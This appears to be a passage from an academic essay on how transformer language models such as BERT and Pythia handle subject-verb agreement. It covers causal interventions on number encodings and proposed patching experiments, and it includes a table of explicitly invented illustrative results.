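Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, changed the number stored inside BERT and watched what happened to the verb. BERT had to choose "is" or "are" for the gap in sentences such as "the author that the teachers admire ___ happy". At each layer, it represents every word by a vector of 768 numbers. Hao and Linzen trained a series of simple classifiers to find directions in which the vectors of singular and plural subjects differ. They then altered a vector $h$ as follows:

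$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_j b_j$$

Here $b_1$ to $b_k$ are the directions and $\lambda_j$ is the vector's value along direction $b_j$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the number information, while $\alpha = 2$ reverses the sign of each value, so the rest of the network should process a singular noun as plural. The effects were largest with eight directions and $\alpha = 5$.

BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time before Hao and Linzen reversed the grammatical number encoded in every word's layer 8 vector, and 15.4% of the time afterwards. Erasing the number would have left it near 50%, so BERT was using the reversed value. The effect was specific to number. Changing the directions that encode number in words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, while changing eight random directions made it far worse. Twenty-five other copies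 of BERT, trained from different starting weights, gave similar results.

Altering only the subject's vector in layer 8 had a much weaker effect, leaving BERT right 57.5% of the time, because some sentences show the subject's number twice. In "the author that admires the teachers", the verb "admires" also shows that "author" is singular, and BERT had spread this information over several words by the middle layers. Without that second clue, as in "the author that the teachers admire", altering the subject's vector alone in any of the early layers made BERT get almost every verb wrong.

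This second result is better evidence about structure. Altering every word also reverses "teachers", so a model that followed the nearest noun would switch verbs too. Altering only "author" shows that the verb depended on that noun. But "author" is again the first noun, so the experiment has the same weakness as Yao and colleagues' sentences.

It also doesn't show that ordinary attraction errors arise this way. With $\alpha = 5$, the value along each direction changes sign and becomes four times as large, which a real attractor is unlikely to cause. A more direct test would start with sentences that the model gets wrong without intervention, check whether the stored number has shifted towards the attractor's, and move it back. Giulianelli and colleagues did something similar when they improved an LSTM's verbs by correcting its activity just after the subject.

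### A combined test

Researchers could patch the number of the subject and the number of the attractor separately in the same sentences. They would first compare the model's behaviour under strong and weak attraction, because a component that contributes equally to both can't explain the difference. Von der Malsburg and Padó's results suggest a suitable contrast: plural attractors after singular subjects lowered the surprisal of the wrong verb by 2.4 bits, while singular attractors after plural subjects lowered it by only 0.4. It would also help to measure each sentence separately, search for components using half of them, and test those components on the other half.

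An adverb should come before the verb, so that neither noun is the last word. Let $L$ be the model's preference for the plural verb after "the slogan on the poster unsurprisingly":

$$L = \log_2 \frac{P(\text{were})}{P(\text{was})}$$

Changing "slogan" to "slogans" gives a new preference, $L^S$, and changing "poster" to "posters" instead gives $L^A$. The researcher then restores the original sentence and patches a single component, $C$, from each of the two changed versions. The shares of the two effects that pass through this component are

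$$R_S(C) = \frac{L^{C \leftarrow S} - L}{L^S - L}, \qquad R_A(C) = \frac{L^{C \leftarrow A} - L}{L^A - L}.$$

These shares become unstable when the attractor's effect is close to zero, so results for weak attraction should also be reported in bits.

The same procedure works for "the marine who the officer often", where the distractor comes first and the subject is the nearest noun. The table uses invented numbers to show what three imaginary systems might do. The main head is the one with the largest effect on the verb after "the slogan on the poster unsurprisingly".

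| Invented result | Strict nearest noun | Rule with interference | Rule plus nearest-noun route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing "slogan" to "slogans" | 0 bits | 12 bits | 12 bits |
| Effect of changing "poster" to "posters" | 12 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Share of the "slogans" effect through the main head | No effect | 70% | 70% |
| Share of the "posters" effect through the main head | 70% | 65% | 5% |
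| Effect of changing "officer" to "officers" | 12 bits | 12 bits | 14 bits |
| Effect of changing "marine" to "marines" | 0 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Share of the "marines" effect through the main head | No effect | 65% | No effect |

The strict heuristic is easy to recognise because the subject has no influence in the first row. No test of verb choice on these preambles could separate the other two systems. In both, the two nouns can shift the verb preference by 14 bits in total, and the attractor accounts for 2 of them, or about 14%. If each system starts with a 7-bit preference for "was", changing "poster" to "posters" raises the error rate from 0.8% to 3.0%, close to the rates implied by von der Malsburg and Padó's averages.

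Patching distinguishes the two systems. In the system with interference, one head collects the subject's number along with some of the attractor's, much as a person might retrieve the wrong noun. In the system with a nearest-noun route, the head collects the subject's number correctly, and the plural of "posters" arrives by another path. The relative clauses provide an independent check. A nearest-noun route should help the model there, since "officer" is both the nearest noun and the correct one, and "marines" should cause no errors.

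In the eleven real transformers, when the subject was singular, "marines" narrowed the gap between the right and wrong verb by about 1 bit on average. This fits interference better than a nearest-noun shortcut, but a weak tendency to follow the first noun would produce the same result. If the head that carries "posters" also carries "marines", one process probably causes both errors. If different heads carry them, the model may have separate shortcuts for nearby nouns and first nouns.

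In a left-to-right transformer, "posters" can't change the vector for the earlier word "slogan", so any confusion must arise at "posters" or later. "Marines" comes before "officer", however, so its number could already have mixed with that of "officer" before the main head reads either word. The head would then seem to carry both numbers, although the mistake happened earlier. Patching one word at a time would reveal this earlier mixing.

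Two precautions follow from the earlier experiments. Verbs inside relative clauses, other than the one being tested, should be in the past tense so that they don't show a noun's number a second time. If patching any single head has little effect, researchers should patch several together before concluding that heads are not involved, because one may make up for another.

### Can behaviour identify a mechanism if the components keep changing?

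Pythia-1b was good at verb agreement for most of its training, even as its agreement circuit shrank and its leading attention head changed. Some researchers might conclude that agreement tests reveal little about mechanisms, since quite different internal arrangements can produce good agreement.

Models differ in how much their grammatical accuracy depends on a small set of units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues, 2025) covers seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters and 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, the researchers located the 1% of units whose activity best distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, and set those units to zero. Averaged over the phenomena, accuracy fell by 20.9 percentage points in a Gemma model but by only 0.8 in a DeepSeek model. Setting random units to zero lowered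 accuracy by an average of 1.7 points across the seven models.

The drop in DeepSeek may be small only because the method found the wrong units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues measured activity at the end of each sentence, after the model had seen the verb, so some of these units may respond to an error without helping to choose the verb. They found that different kinds of agreement, such as "these books" and "the girl saw herself", shared more units with one another than with other phenomena, which suggests some common organisation within each model.

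A stronger argument comes from training, during which the circuit shrinks. Yao and colleagues compare this to cases in which a network first memorises the answers to a task and later replaces them with a smaller, more general solution. If Pythia-1b had done this, its procedure would have changed as well as its components, and average accuracy would not have shown the change.

The opposing argument is that a rule can have many implementations. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished between the goal of a computation, the procedure that achieves it, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Von der Malsburg and Padó use this distinction to explain why people and transformers might behave alike despite their different hardware. Likewise, if two heads in one model both carry the subject's number to the verb, replacing one with the other doesn't change the procedure.

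By the end of training, the leading head was in the last third of the layers in all ten runs of Pythia-410m, although it was rarely the same head. Late in training, one run lost much of its ability to choose the right verb, then relearned it with almost entirely different subject neurons. Only one of the 35 it had needed before was among the 255 it needed afterwards.

A model's behaviour can also show which procedure it uses, even when nothing is known about its internal parts. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) trained transformers to put sentences into the present tense, using examples that fitted agreement with the subject and agreement with the most recent noun equally well. On new sentences where the two rules give different results, such as "my newt near the elephants ran", the transformers systematically made the verb agree with the most recent noun.

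The second argument seems stronger, partly because Pythia-1b's behaviour did change. Its overall accuracy remained high, but failures rose from two to ten, and all the later ones involved attractors. A full error profile might well have detected a change that average accuracy did not show. Researchers could measure the profile at step 2,000 and again at the end of training, using stacked phrases and relative clauses as well as simple preambles. If the profiles match, the new head probably took over the old procedure. Any differences would show which sentences to patch first.
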